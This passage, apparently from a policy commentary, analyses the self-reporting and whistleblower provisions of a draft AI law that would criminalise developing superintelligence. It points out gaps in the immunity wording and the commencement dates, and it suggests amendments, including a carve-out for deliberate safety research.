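The researcher would first have to show that the laboratory had taken the precautions specified in the rules, which might include filtering the training data and testing the model regularly. The laboratory could then report the jump in hacking ability with less fear of a criminal charge, and officials could decide whether to issue an emergency direction for the model. Aviation regulators have a similar arrangement, in which pilots who promptly report certain unintentional mistakes can avoid a penalty.

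The scheme would also reduce liability for someone who gives material help in catching another offender, if they come forward before they are under investigation. A company working with a partner on a prohibited project would then have a reason to report it before the partner does. Competition authorities use the same incentive to break up price-fixing cartels.

A separate whistleblower scheme would provide anonymous channels to law enforcement and make retaliation a crime. People who reported in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the violation would have immunity "under this Part". But that phrase appears in Part 4, on enforcement, while the offenses of developing superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. Under a literal reading, a whistleblower would have immunity for obstructing an inspector but could still face life imprisonment for the project they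 reported.

The draft does not specify whether people who qualify for the self-reporting scheme would get full immunity or only a lighter sentence, and few would confess to a crime that could carry a life sentence without knowing. The act's main offenses would take effect three months after it became law, but the scheme might not exist until three months after that. The scheme's stated purpose covers only accidents, so it would probably not protect a safety researcher who deliberately trained a model to hack.

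Parliament could fix most of this by starting the scheme on the same day as the offenses, extending whistleblower immunity to the whole act, and barring prosecutors from using a qualifying report as evidence against the person who made it. Deliberate safety research would still need its own exemption, perhaps through advance approval from the AI Security Institute.
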